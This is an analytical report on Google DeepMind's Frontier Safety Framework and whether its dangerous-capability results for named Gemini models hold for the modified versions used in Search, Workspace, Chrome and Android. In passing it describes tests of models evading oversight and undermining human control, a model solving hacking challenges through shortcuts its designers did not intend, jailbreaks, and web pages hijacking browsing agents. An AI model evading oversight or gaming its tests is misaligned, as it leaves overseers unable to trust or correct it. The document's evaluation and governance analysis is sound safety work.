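# Google's Frontier Safety Framework and the Gemini models in Search, Workspace, Chrome and Android

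## The Frontier Safety Framework and how Gemini is adapted for products

Google develops Gemini, a family of large AI models, at its laboratory Google DeepMind. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google tests the strongest of these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and publishes the results under the name of the tested model. Many people use Gemini without seeing that name, when they ask a question in Search, have Gmail or Chrome summarize something, or use a writing feature on a phone. They may be using the tested model or a version that Google has trained further, shrunk to fit a phone or surrounded with extra software. This raises the question of whether the published results also hold for the version they use.

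Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the public summary document for one such model, lists the Gemini app and AI Mode (the conversational form of Search) among the places where Google offers the model. This list connects the model's name to specific products, but it doesn't establish whether AI Mode runs exactly the model the document describes.

### What the Framework tests for

Google published the first version of the Framework in May 2024. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. Other developers have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies when Google's was at version 3.0. Under these policies, developers decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, then test for them.

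The Framework covers only the most serious risks from Google's most capable general-purpose models, which Google calls frontier models. Hate speech, sexual content and bad medical advice fall under Google's ordinary content policies, which have their own tests. One can infer little about weapons risk from a good score on those tests, or about compliance with the content policies from a good score on weapons tests.

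The Framework centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm if no protective measures were taken. To set each CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to disaster, then works out the minimum abilities it would need. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google does not quantify "significant" or "severe". Two of the four risk domains have a TCL so far.

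| Risk domain | Tracked level (TCL) | Critical level (CCL) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattack | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
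| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result (exploratory) |
| AI research and misalignment | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | Acceleration: its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation: it can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost |

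Misalignment, in the last row, means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google groups it with AI research because a model that does much of the work of building its successors could spread such a fault, and could also speed up progress beyond what human institutions can keep up with. For the misuse domains in the first three rows, Google counts only the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, so a model that repeats what a web search would find adds little.

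Google sets an alert threshold just below each CCL to catch models that might improve enough to reach the CCL between full rounds of testing. When a model crosses the threshold, Google must examine how close it is to the CCL and prepare a response.

A model does not always pass the TCL, the alert threshold and the CCL in that order. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model crossed the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL, but rules out with "reasonable confidence" that it reached the lower TCL. Google does not explain this combination there. Probably the alert threshold is a cautious trigger that a few strong test results can set off, while the TCL requires a judgment about the risk as a whole.

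Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows most clearly how Google gets from tests to such judgments. To assess the risk of cyberattacks, its researchers took more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. Experts estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and the researchers estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. They then gave the model hacking challenges at the level of an experienced professional to learn how much cheaper it might make a real attack.

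The CBRN tests combined multiple-choice questions, open questions and red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and try to get useful help from the model at each stage of a scenario. The experts compared the model's answers with an answer built using only the internet. Google DeepMind acknowledges that written answers are an uncertain proxy for harm because laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that is hard to put into words, so it also considered early results from a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies protective measures.

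All of this leaves much to Google's discretion. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new TCLs but objected that the Framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This discretion matters particularly for modified models, because Google has to decide whether a change is large enough to call for new tests.

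### Model cards and Framework reports

The public learns of the results mainly through two kinds of document. One is the model card, a short, structured account of how Google designed and evaluated a model. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is typical, lists the earlier model Google built on (Gemini 3.6 Flash), the new model's inputs and outputs, where Google offers it, and its benchmark and content-safety test results. It ends with a table of Framework results by domain. For the architecture, the training data and much else, Google refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card, so they may need to read several cards to understand one model.

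A Framework report covers the same tests at length, giving the threat scenarios, the methods, the scores and the reasoning behind each verdict. Google DeepMind says the reports contain full results and the cards contain summaries. Some models also have a technical report, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares to an academic paper.

Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which critics called a breach of promises it had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, now includes a card for that model, last updated on 27 June 2025. The index has 28 entries under Gemini, the latest from 5 November 2026. The entries are named after models, and none is named after Search, Gmail, Chrome or Gemini Nano, the small model for phones. This does not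 show that Google left those products unassessed, since a product may well run a model that is listed under another name.

### How a product's model can differ from the tested one

Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a family of models that runs from the most capable to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest, which the company built for use at scale. Developers also adapt a model to particular jobs, mostly through changes to its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds.

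The most familiar change is further training, or fine-tuning. A shop might train a general model on thousands of its own customer-service replies until the model answers in the shop's tone and follows its returns policy. Fine-tuning can be slight or very extensive, can change every weight, and makes up much of ordinary model development. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, which distinguishes it from successors that Google built on earlier releases.

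Distillation produces a different, usually smaller model. Suppose a developer wants an app that summarizes voice memos on a phone with no internet connection. A large model writes summaries of a million memos, and the developer trains a small model to reproduce them. The small model may become nearly as good as the large model at summarizing but remain far worse at chemistry or programming. How much of the large model's caution it learns depends a good deal on the examples. If none of them contains a refusal, the small model has had little chance to learn when to refuse.

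Quantization keeps the same model but stores its weights less precisely. A model with three billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on a phone. Quantization teaches the model nothing new, but it slightly changes the model's responses, so the quantized model could answer a request that the original only just refused.

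To make an adapter, the developer trains a small set of extra weights that works alongside the model's original weights, which stay unchanged. One common design represents the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights (about 16.8 million numbers) with two 4,096 by 8 matrices, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4 percent as many. A phone can then store one model and switch between an adapter for proofreading and another for suggesting replies. Even a small adapter can change the model's behavior markedly, because its weights affect every response.

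Developers can also change what people get from Gemini without changing the model's weights. They can write a prompt, a standing instruction that the user doesn't see, such as one telling a bank's assistant to discuss only accounts and cards. They can add retrieval, so that an email assistant finds the airline's confirmation before answering a question about a flight. They can connect tools that let a browser assistant fill in a form. They can also install filters, which are separate checks that block harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user.

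Tools and retrieval can make a model more capable than it is alone. Under the Framework, Google therefore aims to test models with scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and work in steps) and additional computing power, to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. The results apply to more than the model alone, but how far they apply to a later product depends on whether the testers anticipated that kind of system.

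### Capability results and safeguard results

Whether a published finding still holds after any of these changes depends first on the kind of finding. A capability result describes what a model can do when testers try hard to draw it out, while a safeguard result describes how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent harmful use once the model is in service. Developers commonly assess the two separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on whether the model reaches each CCL and TCL, and another on misuse safeguards, with tests of their coverage and their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals). The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that published *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, makes the same distinction in its guidance on cyber risk.

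Suppose testers spend weeks trying to get workable instructions for a nerve agent out of a model with its refusals switched off, and fail. They also find that the filter in the company's chat app stops 98% of requests for such instructions. The company then quantizes the model and puts it into a note-taking app that has no filter. The first finding very likely still holds, since rounding the weights doesn't add chemistry knowledge, but the second doesn't apply to the new app. If the company had instead kept the filter and trained the model on a library of chemistry papers, the filter might stop the same requests as before, but the finding about the model's capability would be out of date.

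Modifying a model or using it in a new product can leave it with weaker safeguards. The Gemini 3 Pro model card lists some safeguards that Google applies during training, including data filtering and reinforcement learning from feedback, and others that belong to the product, such as safety filtering. Later training can weaken the safeguards applied during training, and product-level safeguards protect a new product only if someone adds them to it. Google DeepMind makes the related point that anyone who steals the weights and can modify them may be able to remove the safeguards and access any dangerous capabilities. Google's product teams do not intend to do this, but they also work on weights that contain part of the protection.

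A model's refusals can evidently change between versions even when its dangerous capabilities, as far as Google can tell, do not. The Gemini 3.8 Flash model card reports a mild example. Google judged that the model had no meaningful new capabilities in the Framework's domains compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its score on an automated multilingual content-safety test worsened by 5.4 percentage points. Google DeepMind calls the regression slight, and its reviewers found that the flagged answers were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The test covered ordinary content policy, so it doesn't measure the safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks.

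Another advantage of capability results is that they carry over to weaker models. If a strong model can't do something even when experts push it to, a weaker relative probably can't either. Google DeepMind makes this argument in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. Safeguard results don't carry over in the same way, because a weaker model may well refuse less reliably. The capability argument also holds only if the second model is weaker at the dangerous task itself, and size is a poor guide to that once a developer has specialized a model. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, the Cyber variant produced 2.6 times more correct patches for flaws in Chrome than the best commercial models, which are much larger.

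Which kind of result matters more also depends on whether the model has reached a threshold. Under the Framework, the risk from a model that reaches no TCL or CCL is acceptable for that reason alone. Google may still add safeguards, as it did for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it does not rely on them to accept the risk. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level before it releases the model outside the company. For a CCL, it must support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that others can examine. A product that changes the safeguards on such a model therefore changes the basis on which Google accepted it.

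## What the Framework says about later versions and smaller models

Google names none of its products in the Framework, so whether a model in Search or on a phone needs its own tests depends on what Google means by "model", "frontier" and "external deployment". As far as anyone outside Google can tell, version 3.1 is still current. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, a trade-press article of 23 September, that version 3.1 was the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list more than five months after its publication. In October, Google DeepMind organized its report on Gemini 4 Argon around CCL and TCL assessments, which fits version 3.1, although a successor could keep the same terms. Google has promised to review the Framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

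### What counts as a model

In the glossary to version 3.1, Google DeepMind defines frontier models as general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, whose reasoning and ability to act on their own "near or exceed those of other Google models". Because the comparison is only with Google's own models, a Gemini model can stop counting as frontier when Google releases a stronger one, but not when a competitor does. Google does not explain how close a model's abilities must be, or which other models it has in mind. Taken literally, the definition would cover almost every model, since matching a weak Google model would be enough. On its safety page, Google DeepMind uses the term for its "most powerful foundation models", which is presumably what it means in the Framework too.

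In the glossary, Google also treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Google doesn't define that run, but most likely it means pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. If Google pre-trained a model once and then spent a year post-training it separately for chat, programming and Search, the results would be three versions of one model, and Google would have to do the full assessment of a new model only once.

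Google says "model" can also refer to a single checkpoint or version. A statement that a model has not reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) may therefore be based on tests of one checkpoint while the public uses another.

External deployments are releases to anyone outside Google, and internal deployments are restricted to its employees. The natural reading is that launching a public Search feature is an external deployment, because people outside Google can use it, even though they receive only the model's answers and not the model itself.

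Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments if the "appropriate governance function" finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. If the model has reached a CCL, skipping the assessment also requires a safety case. Google DeepMind defines these deployments as small, private releases to particular groups, such as a few trusted testers, so a feature for millions of Search users could not qualify. The idea is that limited access can keep a release safe even when nobody has established how dangerous the model is.

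Google promises the full assessment before a model's *first* external deployment, and a trial with outside testers is an external deployment. On a strict reading, a public launch after such a trial would be the second external deployment and wouldn't require the full assessment. Google is very unlikely to intend this, since a short trial would then be enough to avoid the assessment, but the rule's wording doesn't exclude it.

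### When a later version needs new tests

The procedure in version 3.1 runs as follows:

1. Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, Google carries out a critical capability assessment, the full test against the TCLs and CCLs.
2. When it completes a post-training run, Google carries out a material capability change assessment on various checkpoints. This lighter check draws on the version's provenance (where it came from), its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks.
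3. Before it deploys a later version externally, Google repeats the full assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, *and* Google believes the gain could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risk. It may run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests to help it decide.
4. For models that are not on the frontier, Google "may" use the lighter check to find out whether they need the full one.

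In step 2, Google DeepMind compares the new version with the last checkpoint that went through the full assessment, which may not be the version just before it. If Google updated a fully tested model five times and each update added two points to its benchmark average, the fifth version would be only two points above the fourth but ten points above the tested checkpoint. Using the older checkpoint as the baseline keeps a series of small gains from going unnoticed. The glossary makes the baseline a little less clear, because its example of a material increase is a version that reaches a CCL "the previous version" had not reached.

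The second condition in step 3 depends on why Google accepted the risk. For a model below every TCL and CCL, the reason is that it lacks dangerous abilities. That reason still holds for a version that is far better at translating poetry, but it might not hold for one that is only slightly better at planning laboratory work, if the earlier version was just short of a threshold. For a model above a misuse threshold, Google can weigh the safeguards, the scale of the deployment, what comparable models already offer and how often people have tried to misuse such models, and a gain in ability could change any of these judgments.

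But the first condition requires a gain in ability, so if a product team's fine-tuning only makes the model refuse less often, Google doesn't have to do a new full assessment. If the model has reached a misuse threshold, Google should catch the problem when it makes the required judgment about the remaining risk. Google DeepMind bases that judgment on how much "the proposed external deployment" adds to the likelihood of harm. That wording suggests a new judgment for each deployment, though Google doesn't specify whether adding an already released model to another product counts as a new deployment. The Framework requires no such judgment for a model below every threshold, which is sensible as far as severe harm goes, because weaker refusals matter less when the model has little dangerous help to give.

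Google does not commit in version 3.1 to publishing the outcome of either assessment. The disclosure section mainly covers telling governments about a model that has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A product's model could pass the lighter check without any public record, so outsiders could not tell whether Google had checked it.

### Three invented variants

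Suppose Google builds a model for Search by taking a frontier model that has had the full assessment and training it further on search queries, so that it writes short answers and links to its sources. The base capabilities still come from the original pre-training, so this is a version of the same model, and Google has to carry out the lighter check. If the size and modalities haven't changed and the benchmark average has fallen from 71 to 70, there is no material increase, and Google relies on the earlier assessment.

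Suppose instead that the extra training included a lot of practice at multi-step research, and the average rose to 80. That increase would be hard to call immaterial, so the need for a full assessment would depend on the second condition. Google could reasonably run only a few automated tests if the original model was far below every threshold, but skipping the full assessment would be much harder to defend if that model had already crossed an alert threshold. These are judgments, and Google gives no figure for "material" in either condition.

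General benchmarks are also poorly suited to this purpose. Extra training on virology papers might hardly change an average score across mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Provenance could give an attentive reviewer a reason to look more closely, if Google takes the word to include the training data. The light tests for dangerous capabilities would be a better safeguard, but they are optional.

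The second variant is a phone model with three billion weights, which Google distills from the large one. Its abilities are well below those of Google's best models, so it isn't a frontier model and needs no full assessment before launch. It is less clear whether it counts as a *version* of the large model. The Framework's wording seems to make it a separate model, because a version requires a shared training run and the phone model had its own. The wording doesn't mention learning from another model's output. One could still argue that the phone model is a version, because most of what it can do came from the large model's training.

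On the first reading, Google has committed to the lighter check, while on the second it only "may" carry one out. Either way, a model this weak would probably not get a full assessment, because of its small size and low benchmark scores. The difference matters more for a small specialist model whose one strong skill is dangerous, because on the second reading Google could skip the check.

Being distilled or smaller than the flagship does not exempt a model from the Framework. A distilled model would be a frontier model if it came close to Google's best in reasoning and independent action, and Google decides what counts as close. If it also counted as a separate model, it would need the full assessment before its first release.

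In the third variant, Google gives the large model new tools, such as a web browser, a place to run code and access to the user's files, without changing its weights. The Framework ties the lighter check to the completion of a post-training run, and this variant involves no new run. Google has already assessed these weights, so the procedure doesn't clearly require another assessment, even though the product can now do things the model could not do without the tools.

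Instead, the protection has to come from the scaffolding used in the original assessment. If the evaluators gave the model a browser and a place to run code, their results should apply fairly well to this product. If the new tool were something they never tried, such as control of laboratory equipment, the results would be much less informative. Google also chooses the scaffolding to suit its threat scenarios, which may not resemble its product plans. A test of hacking ability will naturally include a place to run code, but a test of persuasion might not include access to somebody's email.

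Google may well train a model to use its new tools, and the end of that training would trigger the lighter check again. Google also says it conducts its risk process "as appropriate" before and after deployment, which permits a new assessment of the model with its tools but doesn't require one.

### How the trigger for re-testing has changed

The first version of the Framework left less to judgment about timing. Google has since changed the trigger with every edition.

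| Version | Date | When Google tests again |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | Aims to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Intends to test its most powerful frontier models "regularly", and any of them that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | When a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, until Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one |
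| 3.1 | April 2026 | When a later version has such a gain and the gain could materially undermine the justification for accepting the risk |

In version 1.0, effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. It planned to set its early-warning tests so that a model would trigger them before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. This was only an aim, and "three months of fine-tuning progress" isn't quite the same as three months on the calendar. Still, an outsider who knew that Google had been fine-tuning a model for half a year could have asked for the test results.

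Version 1.0 also dealt with modified models more directly. In a footnote, Google DeepMind included in a model's capabilities those that would result from "any reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. The original model's assessment would in principle have covered the invented Search model, since a company that runs a search engine can foresee adapting its models for search. Google also described safeguards for models "and their descendants", a phrase that would cover the distilled phone model more clearly than the current definition does. In version 3.1, Google still mentions scaffolding and "other augmentations" when it describes its tests, but not fine-tuning.

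In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped the numbers without replacing them with a rule for later versions. The Framework did not clearly require a test for a product variant that was neither among the most powerful models nor exceptionally improved. Version 3.0 distinguished a new model's first external deployment from its later versions, and either kind of capability gain was enough to require a further risk assessment. Google DeepMind explained that such a gain might mean the justification for accepting the risk no longer held. Version 3.1 makes that explanation a second condition, so on paper fewer versions need the full assessment.

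The practical difference may be small, because version 3.0 let Google leave out steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate". Version 3.1 is also broader in some ways. It adds a clause on models that are not at the frontier, though the clause is weak because it covers only what Google "may" do. It also removes the cut-off that let Google stop re-testing a model's later versions once it had deployed a more capable model. Removing the cut-off could make little difference, because a model that Google has clearly surpassed may no longer meet the definition of a frontier model, in which case only the weaker clause would apply.

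### Product reviews and who decides

A variant that needs no new test under the Framework can still go through a review before launch. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its February account of its responsible-AI work, describes separate routes for models and for the applications built on them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications go through Google's launch infrastructure, central risk reviews by experts and application launch forums. The invented browser assistant would normally go through the application reviews, even though no new training had triggered a capability check.

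Google doesn't disclose whether application reviewers consider TCLs and CCLs, or whether they can send a modified model back for a critical capability assessment. It reports that it tests both models and products against its "policies and frameworks", which could include the Frontier Safety Framework, but the product safeguards it describes mostly address other risks. In Chrome, for instance, a separate model can veto the browsing agent's actions, and the user has to confirm purchases. These safeguards help when an agent makes a mistake or a malicious web page hijacks it, but they don't test whether the model could help someone plan an attack.

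It is also unclear who makes decisions under the Framework. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named councils that could approve the response when a model crossed an alert threshold, including its AGI Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.1's only paragraph on governance mentions defined responsibilities and escalation procedures but names no one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review by a team member at the research organization GovAI writing in a personal capacity, criticizes this version for not specifying who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Readers therefore can't tell whether the people who judge the Search model's gains immaterial are the same people who want to launch it.

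The reviewer also finds the Framework vague about when Google would involve outside experts and what information they would receive. Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions, while Google commits only to checking its own adherence internally as part of the yearly review. However, the reviewer thinks the new description of the process makes it clearer when and how Google reassesses new versions. The reviewer also notes that the document now refers to "Google" where earlier editions referred to "Google DeepMind". This may mean that the rules also bind product teams outside Google DeepMind, but the change of name is weak evidence for that.

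There is a good case for leaving Google some discretion. A developer produces many checkpoints, and a full assessment takes scarce experts' time. If every change required one, small corrections would have to wait, including those that make a model safer, and biosecurity experts could spend weeks on a model that only corrects spelling. Fixed thresholds also go out of date. A well-chosen round of training or better scaffolding can improve a dangerous skill with far less than a sixfold increase in effective compute, and a team that knows the limit is five benchmark points can stop at four. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Google's announcement of version 3.0, that the Framework should address risks "in proportion to their severity", with the most rigorous governance kept for the most critical threats.

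These are reasons to keep the threshold for re-testing flexible, but not to leave the decision-maker unnamed or the outcome unpublished. Google named its councils in version 2.0 while leaving itself even more freedom over when to test, and it would take very little effort to state on a model card that a product's version had passed the lighter check.

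## How Google carries results between published Gemini models

Google generally discloses when it skips the full assessment for a model that it publishes by name. In a short paragraph on the cards for most of its smaller Gemini 3 models, Google names a different model, reports that model's results and explains why it expects them to hold for the new model too. This practice, called reliance here, is the best public evidence of how Google might reason about a model inside a product. Google's argument that the results carry over is stronger in some cases than in others.

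### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in late March 2025 without a model card, and critics accused the company of breaking its promises. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Google had told the White House that it would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. Later, at the Seoul summit, Google promised transparency about its risk assessments and their outcomes. On 2 April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published a card a week later.

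The card appeared about three weeks after the launch and was six pages long. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Google promised a longer technical report when the final version of the model became fully available, and said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family".

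Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, objected to that schedule. He thought Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, even though these can behave very differently from the original model. He also suspected that Google had either launched the model before finishing testing or decided to withhold results until the full release. Google denied breaking its promises, but Kahn and Nolan report no answer from the company about fine-tuned versions.

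Google has since published more than Bankston feared, at least for its general-purpose models. Google DeepMind now lists a separate card for nearly every numbered Gemini release, although a card can cover more than one version. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, for example, covered both the March and May versions. Full Framework reports are much rarer, and "once per model family" still described them accurately in late July 2026. At that time, Google DeepMind's safety page listed only the report for Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had released at least six more models in the series.

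### Gemini 3 Pro and its earlier version

Google DeepMind writes in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that it ran its full suite of tests on the model and that the model reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL). The report's detailed sections show that the company ran some of the most important tests on "a similar earlier version".

| Tests | Version tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) | Earlier version, with limited further tests on the final one | Answers mostly saved time and lacked the detail or novelty to help much |
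| Cyberattack | Final version | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 newer ones that simulate a whole attack |
| Harmful manipulation | Several versions, including the final one | More persuasive than printed arguments on most measures, but not measurably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| AI research | Several versions, including the final one | Substantially below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment | Earlier version | Solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges |
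| Outside testers, all domains | Earlier version | Consistent with Google's own findings |

In the cyber tests, Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL. Google's researchers gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. Most of these challenges isolate a single skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 by taking a shortcut the designers had not intended, but the experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them without the shortcut. The 13 newer challenges require several stages of an attack in sequence, and the model completed none of them from start to finish.

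Google says it relied on the earlier version in each case because its general capability tests had found no material change between the two versions. For CBRN, it also ran the limited tests on the final version as a precaution and did not find enough evidence to justify repeating the full evaluation. For misalignment, it reports no such extra tests and says only that it expected performance to be similar.

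This seems reasonable, because expert red-teaming takes time and outside testers need access well before a launch. A developer that waited for the final version would have to delay the release or rush the tests. But readers have to take the word "similar" on trust, because Google doesn't disclose how much older the tested version was, what training came afterwards or what the limited tests consisted of.

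Some of the CBRN evidence came from an even earlier laboratory trial, which tested whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical biology work. Google treated the results as a useful signal about how written help translates into practical success, rather than as results for Gemini 3 Pro.

### The Flash models, card by card

Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line of Gemini models, and Flash-Lite is even cheaper. Google built Gemini 3 Flash, the first Flash model in the series, on Gemini 3 Pro and relied on the larger model's results.

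Google's next full assessment, in February 2026, was of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the company's testing schedule, which it calls a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold for a CCL, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach that CCL. Google tests at fixed intervals, whose length the card doesn't give, and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below every alert threshold except the one for cyberattack.

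Google then relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results for four smaller models between March and July. Google DeepMind reports this in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Parent model | Model that got the full assessment | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 3 Pro | 3 Pro | 3 Flash is less capable |
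| 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | 3 Pro | 3.1 Pro | 3.1 Flash-Lite is less capable |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | 3.1 Pro | No meaningful new capabilities or material gains relevant to frontier safety; extra cyber tests |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Pro | No meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the Framework's domains |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro | Same as for 3.5 Flash-Lite; extra cyber tests |
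| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | None needed |
| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | 3.7 Flash | No meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the Framework's domains |

The last column contains two different arguments. For 3 Flash, Google relies on a more capable model, and for 3.8 Flash it relies on an earlier version. Google presents 3.8 Flash as better than 3.7 Flash in general and argues only that it hasn't improved much at anything dangerous. The argument from a more capable model holds however much further training the new model gets, as long as the new model remains weaker in the relevant skills. The argument from an earlier version depends on how much has changed since the tests and how well Google has measured the change.

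The three models that Google released between May and July fall somewhere in between. Google calls 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model" in all three cards, which suggests that it is still arguing from a more capable model. But it no longer describes the new models as less capable, and it uses the same wording about new capabilities that it later used for 3.8 Flash. 3.1 Pro is also not an earlier version of any of the three models. Google built it on 3 Pro, and the Flash models descend from 3 Pro by a separate route.

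The CBRN conclusion for 3 Flash also depends on two successive inferences. Google DeepMind relied on the results for 3 Pro, which came largely from the earlier version of 3 Pro. Both inferences may well be sound, but readers of the 3 Flash card would learn of the second only by opening the 3 Pro report.

### What "less capable" has to mean

Results from a more capable model carry over only if that model is more capable in each domain the Framework covers, so a higher average isn't enough. Even on average, 3 Flash was barely behind 3 Pro. *Gemini 3 Flash*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, gives 3 Flash 152 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and 153 to the model Google released on 18 November 2025, the date of the 3 Pro card. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, 3 Flash was slightly ahead, at 34% against 31%. A one-point gap on a general index can't establish which model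 is better at planning a cyberattack. Google may have had better evidence from its own tests, but it published none in the card.

The argument is probably strongest for CBRN. A model would help a weapons builder largely through specialized knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a failed virology procedure, and smaller models tend to retain less of it. "Less capable" would have to mean that the model's help is no more accurate, complete or novel than that of the model it is compared with, at any stage of Google's scenarios. A small model without further training on biology would usually meet that condition.

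The argument is harder to apply to cyberattack, because Google wants to know how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs, and a weaker model could reduce them more if it is also cheaper. Suppose a large model finds a certain kind of flaw in 30% of attempts and a small one finds it in 20%, but the small one costs a quarter as much per attempt. An attacker could make four attempts with the small model for the price of one with the large model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

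In its own tests, Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro performed considerably worse at cyber tasks in Deep Think mode, which uses much more computing power per answer, once running costs were included. By the same reasoning, a Flash model should count as less capable at cyber tasks only if it is weaker at the same cost.

General ability is a poor predictor of how a model performs on manipulation tests. Gemini 3 Pro was a much stronger model than 2.5 Pro, but Google's study of 610 people found no statistically significant difference in how well the two changed people's minds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger still, and its best result relative to the non-AI baseline was the same as 3 Pro's. So a model with lower benchmark scores could easily be just as persuasive. Google's conclusion is still plausible because persuasiveness has changed little between models and the results have stayed below the alert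 threshold, but neither reason depends much on the new model being less capable.

The clearest counterexample comes from the misalignment tests, where Google found that 3 Pro did not consistently improve on 2.5 Pro's scores for stealth and situational awareness, and in many cases did worse. A less capable model can therefore score higher than a more capable one on these tests. To rely on one model's results for another in this domain, Google would need to compare the two models on these tests or show that both are far below the threshold.

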